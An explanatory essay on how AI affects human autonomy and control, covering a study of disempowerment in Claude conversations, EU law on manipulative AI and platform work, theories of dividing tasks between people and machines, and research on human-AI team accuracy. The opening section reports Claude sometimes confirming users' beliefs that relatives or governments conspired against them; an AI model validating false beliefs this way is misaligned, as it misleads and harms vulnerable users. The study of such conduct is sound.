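To see what happens outside experiments, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 for their paper *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what happened to the user afterwards.

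Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that the government or their relatives were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe distortion of reality would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

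Sometimes users' own words suggested that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. People who still hold a false belief can't object to it the way they can regret a message they sent, so a company that relies on user satisfaction to detect harm will miss some of the worst cases.

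None of this shows that Claude manipulated people. Users often asked it what to do or pressed it to agree with them, and choosing to follow advice isn't a loss of autonomy in itself. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Still, the number of harmed users may be higher than estimated, because the researchers saw single conversations and few people return to report a regret.

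### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

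This would probably not help the shopper, because a coat she can return is hardly a significant harm. A gambling app that used the same trick might well cause one. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a year of such purchases might count. The company could also argue that nothing was "purposefully manipulative" if the system had learned to use her mood without anyone telling it to.

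A second ban protects people whose vulnerability comes from their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It doesn't list low mood, though a depressive illness might count as a disability. This ban also requires significant harm. Article 5 restricts AI systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, but not in shops. Consumer law may be more useful to a shopper in a low mood, because EU rules on unfair commercial practices don't require significant harm.

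Most sycophancy also falls outside Article 5, since developers rarely intend it and the harm to any one user is usually small. The Act is closest to the view that manipulation bypasses reason. It has no general ban on systems built without regard for whether they give people good reasons.

### Power over people at work

A company can also subordinate people without tricking them. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an order he dislikes, but he is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. On this view, an AI system subordinates people when it gives someone else, usually the company that controls the software, power over their choices that they cannot check.

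A company can dominate a courier who delivers meals for its app even if he has earned well for a year. The app offers him jobs, sets the pay for each one and times his deliveries. The company dominates him if it can change the pay formula overnight, keep it secret and close his account without hearing his side. He may be free to refuse any job, but this gives him little protection if refusals count against him later. Leaving protects him only if he can find other work on better terms.

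Pettit's idea doesn't condemn every order an employer gives. An employer's power is less arbitrary when workers have contracts, unions and courts that can restrain it. Software can also limit this power by following a fixed rule. If it gives each job to the nearest courier, a dispatcher can't save the best jobs for his friends. But this helps couriers only as long as the company can't change the rule whenever it likes.

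Companies can combine this power with manipulation. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber would tell drivers who tried to log off that they were close to an earnings target. Drivers who depended on the app for their income had good reason to take such messages seriously, even when the target was arbitrary.

The EU's Platform Work Directive limits what companies like these can do. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough trained staff to oversee their automated systems, give them authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for using it. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. Workers can demand an explanation of important decisions and request a human review, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks.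 Platforms also may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, a protection that will cover the courier but not the shopper.

These rules would give the courier reasons and a hearing if he lost his account, but no say over his pay formula, and the app could still set his tasks and pay automatically. Representatives of employed platform workers have a right to be consulted about major changes to the software, but they can't veto them.

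The directive came into force in December 2024, but EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. As of early October 2026, a courier whose country hasn't done so generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. It also applies only to digital labour platforms, so it doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse employee whose scanner sets the pace of her work.

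## How should tasks be divided between people and machines?

When a handheld scanner sets a warehouse worker's pace, someone has decided that software will plan the work and a person will carry it out. This is an example of function allocation, which means deciding which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to people and which go to machines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about how to do this since 1951, and they developed most of their theories to fix faults in earlier ones.

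### Fitts's list

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) planned a research programme for the US board developing new air traffic equipment. The ten psychologists had to predict what controllers and pilots would still do in future systems, so they compared people with the machines of their day. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and with precise force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and making other deductions, and doing many things at once.

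Engineers later turned this comparison into a rule that each function should go to whichever side does it better. The rule became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Fitts and colleagues had been more careful than that, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They also considered the controller's job as well as her abilities. Her work should be interesting in itself, they argued, and should keep her active, because people who only watch a machine become bored and inattentive. They concluded that machines should generally monitor people, not the other way round. Railways had long left the movement of trains to people and most of the protection against collisions to automatic equipment. In the same way, a machine could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the committee that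 submitted the report expected readers to dispute this advice.

The Fitts list still has defenders. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) argue that it captures the most important pattern in automation, that people automate a function when a machine does it better. But they defend it as a theory that explains past decisions, not as a guide to new ones, which is a large concession because designers have new decisions to make. They also acknowledge that it leaves out tiredness, job satisfaction, cost and the connections between tasks.

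The human side of Fitts's list has shrunk, too. An AI system that outscores physicians on difficult published cases is doing work that once seemed to need human judgment and recall. Fitts himself had turned against the list by 1962, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Complements, not competitors

Nehemiah Jordan replied in 1963 that comparing people with machines was a mistake. He accepted the facts in the list but objected that engineers can make the comparison only by describing the person in machine terms, such as speed, force and error rate. Once they have described a task that precisely, they can usually build a machine to do it, so the method leads them to design people out of the system. Fitts had made a similar point a year earlier, writing that if engineers couldn't build a machine to match a person at some function, it was only because psychologists understood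 that function so poorly.

Jordan preferred to treat people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse, so a designer should ask how the two can do a task together. For example, the head-scan tool applies the same measurements at any hour, and the radiologist can call the ward when a scan doesn't fit the patient's symptoms.

De Winter and Dodou answer that Jordan's objection doesn't apply to the list, because the human abilities on it include some that nobody could describe mechanically. That answer is less convincing now that developers train AI systems on examples and don't need to know exactly how a radiologist recognises a bleed. A machine can therefore take over a task that nobody fully understands. Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines has also weakened, since a chatbot is fairly flexible and not very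 consistent.

His idea that people and machines complement each other also didn't show designers how much of a task to automate.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described a range of ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. The scale later took this form:

1. The person does everything without help.
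2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if she asks.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it selects the case for reporting.
10. It decides and acts, ignoring the person.

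The scale made it possible to describe options between "manual" and "automatic". The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than some others because it moves the person from being in the loop to being on the loop. If she is distracted, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

But a level, like the loop labels, describes a single function better than a whole device. The head-scan tool is at level 4 when it suggests a bleed and at level 7 or above when it reorders the queue. The scale also focuses on choosing and acting, so a computer that only collects and filters information would score low, even if it determined everything the person saw before she chose.

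### Four stages, each with its own level

Sheridan himself helped to fix this fault in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A navigation app gathers traffic reports, predicts where jams will form and picks a route, but the driver still has to steer. Basic cruise control mostly automates acting, because the driver chooses the speed.

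Engineers using the model first compare how each design would affect the person working with it. A design might overload her, leave her with a poor grasp of the situation, encourage her to stop checking, or weaken her skills. Engineers then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do, and revise the design if necessary.

Separating the stages also let researchers look for the point at which automation starts to cause problems. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments on older kinds of automation. More automation generally improved results while the system worked, but people coped worse when it failed. Those losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. A plausible explanation is that people can stop thinking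 about the situation once the system chooses for them.

This pattern is less certain outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the automation researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial situations to the problems of people who design real systems. An experienced crew has procedures, colleagues and years of training that a volunteer in an experiment usually lacks, so it's reasonable to be cautious at the boundary between analysis and decision, but not to treat it as a fixed rule.

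### What happens to the rest of the job

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked an assumption they saw behind function allocation in general, that designers can give a person's task to a machine and leave the rest of her job unchanged. Critics call this the substitution myth. In practice, someone has to set the machine up, keep track of what it is doing, check its output and, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, take over when it fails. Dekker and Woods argued that using a computer's strengths gives people new strengths and weaknesses that are hard to predict, rather than simply making up for a human weakness.

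*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) analysed articles and Reddit discussions by people who design websites and apps. Many of these designers expected AI to free them from repetitive work. But one who had considered using it to find themes in research notes wrote that having to verify the results undid the argument that it would save time. This post illustrates how checking can become a task nobody planned for, though posts like it can't show how often that happens.

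Shukla and colleagues also object that the size of a "function" is often arbitrary. A hospital could treat reading a head scan as one function or as twenty, and that choice might change how it divides the work even though it has learned nothing new about the radiologist or the tool.

Both sides already agreed with part of this criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues had written two years before Dekker and Woods that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. The two sides disagreed more about what designers should do next. Dekker and Woods wanted them to stop asking who should do what and work on making automated systems good "team players". According to de Winter and Dodou, Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up on allocation. Sheridan added that researchers had yet to explain human-machine cooperation in terms people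 could use.

Lintern's reply is persuasive but incomplete. A hospital that buys a head-scan tool has to decide whether a report can go out without a signature, and "make them good teammates" doesn't help with that decision. Stages and levels let the hospital's managers compare two designs, but they still need to ask what new work each design would create and who would have time to do it.

### Can automation and control rise together?

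The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* for more human control as automation increases. He thinks the ten-level scale makes this goal look impossible, because each increase in automation on a single scale reduces human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he proposed treating the amount of automation and the amount of human control as separate dimensions.

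A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control and little automation. An airbag is the reverse, because no driver could react in time to operate it. Shneiderman's example of a device with plenty of both is the phone camera. Its software sets the focus and exposure, while the user chooses the subject and the moment, can adjust the settings, and can retake a bad picture. He argues that designers should usually aim for this combination, although some products need to stay at one extreme.

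The camera easily combines automation with user control partly because the software controls the exposure while the user controls the framing. When both control the same function, one has to override the other. Software that stops an air traffic controller from putting two aircraft in the same space, as Fitts and colleagues recommended, is useful precisely because it reduces her control at that point. Shneiderman's two dimensions therefore work best when designers apply them to each function separately, as with the four stages.

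A person can also have more control on paper than in practice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish formal authority from effective influence. A research system that selects which hypotheses a scientist sees can shape her decision even though only she has the right to approve it. Adding buttons and settings wouldn't restore the hypotheses the system filtered out.

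Shneiderman has also criticised the "team player" ideal, because he fears that people who treat AI as a teammate will lose control of it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, seeks a middle position in which AI systems can be both tools and collaborators, provided that people keep leadership and final authority. If final authority meant a right to intervene in every action, airbags would be unacceptable, so it is more workable for people to decide in advance where a machine may act without them and to be able to change that decision later.

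### Mapping who depends on whom

A designer who wants people and machines to work together must know what each needs from the other. *Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for working this out, called interdependence analysis.

Designers break the work into small tasks and list the abilities each one requires. For every plausible arrangement, they name one party as the performer and rate that party with a colour. Green means the performer can do the task reliably alone, yellow that it can do the task but not perfectly, orange that it needs help, and red that it can't do the task. They also rate the other party on whether its help might make the work more efficient, might make it more reliable, is indispensable, or is impossible to give.

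The head-scan tool would get a yellow for spotting small bleeds, and the radiologist could make the result more reliable. The tool might get an orange for working out whether a bleed explains the patient's symptoms, because someone has to supply her history. The combination of performer and helper matters more than the colour of either alone. If a performer is imperfect and nobody can help, the arrangement has a weak point that a list of strengths would not show.

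Wherever the analysis shows that one party depends on the other, the designers ask whether each can observe, predict and direct what the other does. The radiologist, for example, might need to see which region raised the tool's score, know that the tool often mistakes calcification for blood, and be able to make it ignore an old scar. The designers can then turn "work as a team" into a list of things to build, which partly answers Sheridan's complaint.

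Johnson's team used the approach when it won the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which people guided simulated robots through disaster tasks. We can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The ratings are also judgments, and an update to an AI model can make them outdated.

### Requirements for a good division

None of these theories gives a formula for the best allocation, but designers can use them to rule out bad ones. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett reviewed the field in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014). Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on research into what makes a job good for the person who does it. Together with the newer work on authority, they suggest seven requirements:

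1. Each party can perform every function it receives. This is all that the old rule about strengths covers.
2. Each party can also manage the whole set at once. A radiologist may be able to check any one draft report, but not sixty of them during a busy hour.
3. The functions form a coherent role. If she sees only the scans that a tool found difficult, she may lose her sense of what ordinary ones look like.
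4. Authority matches responsibility. If a tool can release reports for which she must answer, she has to watch every release, even though the hospital counted that work as automated.
5. The coordination is worth its cost. Dividing a five-minute task in two makes little sense if explaining the first half takes four minutes.
6. The arrangement still works when conditions change, for example on a crowded night or after a server failure. Some designs shift tasks between person and machine as the workload rises, but then both need to know who is doing what.
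7. The work is worth doing. Herrmann asks for complete tasks that include planning, carrying out and checking, with room for decisions, feedback on results, contact with colleagues and chances to learn. People shouldn't be left with only the marginal tasks.

For the fourth requirement, Zheng and colleagues suggest writing down each activity, who performs it, and who has authority over each decision it involves. This can expose gaps that job titles don't show. For instance, an AI "critic" in a research system may find a flaw in an experiment but lack the power to stop it. Zheng and colleagues also consider human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

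These requirements can conflict, since a complete and interesting job may be slower than a fragmented one. The 2013 article *Function allocation in complex systems* therefore recommends making allocation an explicit step early in design and involving several groups of stakeholders. They should use evidence, discuss the options in terms of risk, and revisit the decision as they learn more. Timing matters because if a hospital consults its radiologists only after signing the contract, they may be able to change only minor details, such as the colour of a warning box.

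### Two ways to divide a head scan

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two ways to use its head-scan tool. The tool could read the scans first and clear those that look normal, or the radiologist could read them first and the tool could check her readings.

| Stage | Tool first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The tool takes in every scan and puts suspicious ones at the top of the queue. | Software brings up every scan with the patient's history, in an order set by the ward. |
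| Analysing it | The tool scores each scan for signs of bleeding. | The radiologist examines the scan and records a finding. Only then does the tool show its own result. |
| Deciding | The tool classes low-scoring scans as clear and drafts their reports. The radiologist decides on the rest. | The radiologist decides, looking again if the tool disagrees. |
| Acting | Drafts for cleared scans go out after ten minutes unless the radiologist stops them. She signs the other reports. | The radiologist signs every report, and software sends it to the ward. |

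When the tool goes first, the radiologist sees only the draft and a low score for a cleared scan unless she opens it. She doesn't see that the patient fell downstairs and takes blood thinners. She can stop the report, but she has little reason to look at it because the tool has put the scan among those least likely to need her attention. The hospital is using level 6 of the ten-level scale for these reports, which gives her a limited time to stop each one before it goes out automatically. If she spends more than ten minutes on a difficult scan, other reports may go out unseen.

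When the radiologist reads the scan first, she has the history, the images and her own opinion before she sees the tool's result. If the tool marks a region she passed over, she can compare that with her own reading, and if it misses a bleed she saw, she can keep her finding. The tool is monitoring her, much as Fitts and colleagues recommended. She still gets no warning when both miss the same bleed.

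The difference in workload is just as large. Suppose that under the first arrangement the hospital can give her 240 scans in an eight-hour shift, of which the tool flags 80. If she spends five minutes on each flagged scan, she has 80 minutes left for the other 160, or 30 seconds each. That is hardly enough time to open the images, and too little to judge whether the draft is right. The hospital could truthfully say that a radiologist can veto every report, but the arrangement would fail the requirement of a manageable load. It would also fail on authority and responsibility if she had to answer for reports she had no time to check.

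Suppose instead that she reads every scan first, which takes four minutes, and spends another five minutes on the one in ten where the tool disagrees. That averages four and a half minutes per scan, so she can finish about 106 in a shift, less than half as many. She does the whole task herself and keeps practising it. If the tool's server fails, she loses a second opinion, whereas a colleague who relied on the tool to clear scans would face a long queue of unsorted ones.

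Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, report a rule that would let the hospital use both arrangements. The rule comes from a 2023 study by Dai and Singh, who recommended AI as a first screen for low-risk patients, to avoid unnecessary treatment, and as a second opinion for high-risk patients, to reduce missed diagnoses. For uncertain cases, leaving AI out sometimes gave the best results. Afroogh and colleagues extend the rule to tasks in general, which is questionable because they define risk as the harm an error could do. By that definition, a patient who is unlikely to have a bleed could still be high-risk, because a missed bleed could be fatal. They also claim that no effective division would leave people to work without AI, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about uncertain cases.

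The right choice for this hospital depends partly on what would happen to the scans left unread under the slower arrangement. If the hospital could hire another radiologist, the case for having radiologists read first would be strong. If 130 patients would have to wait until morning instead, the delay might do more harm than the tool's mistakes.

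## Do people and AI do better together than apart?

The hospital wants its radiologist and its head-scan tool to catch more bleeds together than either would alone. Researchers have compared people and AI working together and alone in hundreds of experiments, on tasks from diagnosis to writing. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone.

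### The results so far

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of earlier ones. AI agents did most of the work. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 420 peer-reviewed English-language papers that reported experiments with generative AI, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from them. The agents keep adding papers, so the figures here are as of 26 October 2026.

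People working with AI performed better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a typical spread of 10 points. With an effect of 0.53, people working with AI would average 65.3. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person working with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone. If the stronger party averaged 70, an effect of −0.35 would put the pair's average at 66.5.

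The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, giving 171 effect sizes, and they may not be typical of the rest. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 outliers, the loss shrank to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because whichever scored higher in an experiment, the people or the AI, may have been a little lucky. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which could mean that some small studies with disappointing results were never published.

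The AI agents may have made mistakes too. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

The same team had published a conventional meta-analysis two years earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, so its results are dated. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the similar pattern suggests that the move to generative AI was not by itself enough to close that gap.

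### When the combination helps

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments illustrates the difference using the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, still less than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment.

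The 2026 results give this idea less support. People gained a lot from AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. When the person is stronger, a team that outperforms the person alone also outperforms the AI alone, so the newer experiments give less reason to expect that an expert will gain much from a weaker AI.

The type of task may also matter. In 2024, working together hurt performance when pairs chose between fixed options and seemed to help a little when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could have been due to chance. In the newer experiments, AI outperformed people mainly on decisions, while the two did about equally well on creative tasks.

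Vaccaro and colleagues' most useful finding for anyone designing a job is that people and AI together showed larger gains over people alone, and compared better with whichever was stronger alone, when they handled different parts of a task. In most of the earlier decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision and the person had the last word. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance.

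The evidence for dividing the work is still limited. If dividing it made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large, measured against the stronger party, about 3% of the time, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experimenters may also choose to divide the tasks that are easiest to divide. The same doubts apply to the findings that people gained more when the AI explained its answers and that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all of these as ideas for new experiments.

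### A hundred decisions

Simple arithmetic shows why a pair can easily fall short of the stronger party. Suppose the radiologist and the tool each decide whether 100 scans show a bleed, with these results:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 75 | 5 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 15 | 5 |

Of 100 scans, the tool alone gets 90 right and the radiologist alone gets 80. They agree on 80 scans, including 5 that both get wrong, where their agreement gives her no reason to look again. The pair's score then depends on how she settles the 20 disagreements. If she always picked the right answer, the pair would score 95. If she tossed a coin, she would get about 10 of the 20 right and the pair would score 85. If she always followed the tool, the pair would score 90, the same as the tool alone.

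The pair therefore beats the tool only if she settles more than 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly. That would be hard, since her own first answer was right in only 5 of them. If she settles between 6 and 14 correctly, the pair does better than she does alone but worse than the tool.

The same arithmetic suggests why it matters who is stronger when the person makes the final decision. If we swap the two results, she scores 90 without using the tool, and she scores higher still if she defers to it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. With the original numbers, she scores 10 points below the tool if she ignores it.

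Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this result. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the pair keeps any answer both parties gave. The pair then beats both parties if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. When the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right.
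2. When the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than she is right.

The first condition makes the pair better than the AI, and the second makes it better than the person.

Campagner and colleagues looked at seven clinical studies. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI system (simulated in five of the studies) and made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's advice. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed were usually wrong.

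In a study of knee scans, for example, radiologists scored 76% alone, the AI scored 80%, and radiologists with the AI's advice scored 77%. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer 440 times, but they were right in only 202 of those 440 cases. By contrast, endoscopists who judged videos of bowel lesions scored 77% alone and 80% with an AI that scored 73%. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right in 954 of 1,205 cases.

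In the four failures, the clinicians seem to have relied on the AI too little. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in all four studies kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements, and they lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Committing to a diagnosis first may have made them stubborn. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which people rely so heavily on a strong AI that they stop correcting it.

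Doctors have ignored good advice in other studies too. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also describe a 2024 trial of GPT-4, which is now long outdated. Physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. People also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

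### Letting the system choose who decides

If people are bad at settling disagreements with an AI system, a hospital could avoid them by giving each scan to either a person or the system. Learning to defer is a way to train the system to make that choice. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), the idea goes back to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a more formal framework in 2020. The system learns to estimate both its own performance and the person's, instead of handing over every scan it finds difficult, because the person may find some of those scans even harder.

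Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state the best possible rule when all errors count equally. The system should defer when

*P*(person is right | case) > *P*(model's best answer is right | case).

If the tool's best answer has an 80% chance of being right and the radiologist gets 85% of such scans right, the scan should go to her. If the tool's chance is 97%, the tool should handle the scan. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a fee for consulting an expert, so the system should do so only if the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee.

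To learn the rule, the system needs past cases that include the scan, the true diagnosis and the radiologist's own answer. Hospitals may not have all three. The true diagnosis can take weeks to emerge, and if the radiologist saw the tool's marks before writing her report, the report doesn't show what she would have decided alone.

The rule can also go out of date when the person's accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Suppose the rule is based on our radiologist being right 85% of the time, but her accuracy has fallen to 75%. It will keep sending her scans that the tool would get right 80% of the time.

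Mou and colleagues measured such losses by simulating a person whose accuracy in labelling photographs rose and fell like a real annotator's. The largest improvement was for one annotator, from 90.4% of photographs labelled correctly under a fixed rule to 93.7% under a rule that allowed for the changes. The improvement was about 2 percentage points for a second annotator and 1 for a third. Mou and colleagues haven't tested the method with working clinicians.

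With a rule that adapts, the system can measure how well the radiologist is doing only on the scans it sends her. If it stops sending them when she is tired, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her a scan now and then to check.

Changes to the AI cause similar trouble. If an update improves the tool, the old rule may still send the radiologist scans that the tool would now read better than she would. If an update makes the tool worse at some kinds of scan, the rule may still assign it scans that she should see. People's habits can also go out of date, and Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which a better AI model made the team perform worse.

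Even with perfect records and no changes, the system has trouble detecting when the person has information it lacks. For example, two scans may look identical to the tool, but the radiologist has heard from the ward that one of the patients fell downstairs, so she is much more likely to read that scan correctly. The tool can use only her average success on scans that look like these, so it will treat both the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this problem grows with the person's expertise and that no amount of training removes it if the person relies on information the system can't observe.

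Learning to defer also takes away some of the radiologist's control, because the system chooses which decisions she makes. Mou and colleagues warn that this can weaken oversight if the system is wrong about its own ability. They want experts to keep the power to override it. They add that employers could use the records of each expert's mistakes to monitor their staff.

### No free lunch

It would be much easier to skip the training data and let the more confident party decide. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no simple rule of this kind is safe. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

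1. The answer is yes or no, and the score is the share of correct answers.
2. Each party states a probability and is calibrated. For example, of all the scans to which the tool gives a 70% chance of a bleed, 70% do show one.
3. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into an answer, using no other information and no randomness.
4. The two parties' predictions may be related in any way at all.

Under these assumptions, a rule that is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party must in effect always follow the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain. (How the rule breaks an exact 50–50 tie doesn't affect accuracy.) Averaging the two probabilities therefore lacks this guarantee, as does following the more confident party.

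An example built in the same way as their proof shows what can go wrong. The radiologist and the tool give these probabilities of a bleed for 34 scans:

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist | Tool | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Bleed | 80% | 100% | Bleed |
| 3 | No bleed | 80% | 40% | Bleed (wrong) |
| 2 | Bleed | 100% | 40% | Bleed |
| 3 | Bleed | 60% | 20% | No bleed (wrong) |
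| 12 | No bleed | 0% | 20% | No bleed |
| 2 | No bleed | 60% | 0% | No bleed |

The radiologist and the tool are both perfectly calibrated. For example, she gives 15 scans an 80% chance of showing a bleed, and 12 of them do. Each alone would get 29 scans right, but following whichever is more confident gets only 28, because her 80% is accurate across all 15 scans but badly wrong for the 3 on which the tool disagrees with her.

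The theorem implies only that calibrated probabilities can't guarantee that people and AI will do well together, not that they usually do badly. A hospital can avoid this limit by collecting data on how the radiologist's and the AI's answers relate to each other and to the truth, as learning to defer does. Combining their opinions is also safer when their errors are independent, but a hospital can't assume that they are, because a blurred scan may mislead both. The radiologist can also avoid the limit by looking at the images again.

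Peng and colleagues interpret their result as leaving one safe arrangement, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This works only if the second party is certain and has good reason to be. Peng and colleagues don't know whether their theorem holds for questions with more than two answers. With a score based on squared error, which penalises a probability more the further it is from the truth, averaging the two parties' probabilities never gives a worse score than the worse party would get alone.

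### What short experiments leave out

A typical experiment measures performance on a set of tasks but doesn't follow the participants afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning, whether people keep their skills, or an organisation's results over time. A radiologist who uses an AI tool might learn which of its mistakes to look for and get better at resolving her disagreements with it, but she might also get worse at reading scans without it.

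The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which experienced endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. But the study followed only 19 endoscopists, the patients differed between the two periods, and the detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, which offers some reassurance, but it is unclear whether the same is true of AI systems that replace much more of a person's thinking.

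People's impressions are a poor measure of whether AI helps them. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed since then, but a hospital that relied on its radiologists' impressions of AI could make the same mistake.

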